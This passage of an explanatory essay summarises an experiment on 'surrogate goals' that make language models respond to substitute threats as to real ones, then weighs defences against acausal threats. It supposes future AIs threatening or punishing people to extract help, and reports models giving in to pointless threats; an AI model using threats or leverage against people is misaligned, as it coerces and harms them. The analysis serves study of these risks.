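| Simple prompt | Much less accurate than the other methods | A little over 5 percentage points if the model reasoned first, more than 10 if it didn't |
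| Fine-tuning | Most accurate | About 9 percentage points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method overall because it has the fewest side effects. When the method detects no surrogate threat, the model answers the original question as usual. However, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the researchers got usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

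The experiment shows that fairly simple methods can make a model treat two kinds of threat alike. It is weaker evidence of how models respond to threats by default. In early tests, some models never gave in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write more elaborate instructions before they could compare the methods. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones might do better with a simple prompt.

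There are larger obstacles to using these results against acausal threats. Every agent in the experiment read a description of the threat, including who was making it and what they wanted. The three-step method depends on this text, because the model has to detect a threat before translating it. A person who only imagines a future AI has received no such text to translate. She could imagine the AI threatening to burn money, but this wouldn't change what the real AI would do.

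The experiment also covered only the target's side. No threatener had to learn about the surrogate goal, decide whether to believe in it, or choose between the two threats. In an acausal setting, surrogate goals need the link in both directions, because the threatener would have to learn about the goal and judge whether it was real by predicting the target, and the target's response would have to depend on which threat the threatener had actually adopted.

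They also work better for an AI agent than for a person. A programmer may be able to make an agent care equally about rumours and burning money, but nobody can decide to fear the burning of a few banknotes as much as torture. A spiteful AI wouldn't accept the substitute anyway, because it would want to hurt the person. The idea might be much more useful to two AIs that could inspect each other.

In the table, the last column assumes that people's conduct doesn't vary with the AI's real policy.

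| Defence | Link it needs | What it adds without backward dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to give in | Forward link, but no human model of the AI | Saves what the person would have given up, and may correct an AI that overestimates its influence |
| Not thinking about it | None, since it removes the person's idea of the AI | May spare her distress, but doesn't make her a worse target |
| Rival threateners | None, and it works best when she has no evidence about any particular AI | Gives a frightened person less reason to help |
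| Norms among advanced agents | Links between AIs or civilisations | May restrain an AI that punishes people to impress others |
| Counter-threats | Forward link, including evidence that people would follow through | May discourage an AI from harming people for other reasons |
| Surrogate goals | Both directions | Nothing, because the AI has no useful threat to redirect |
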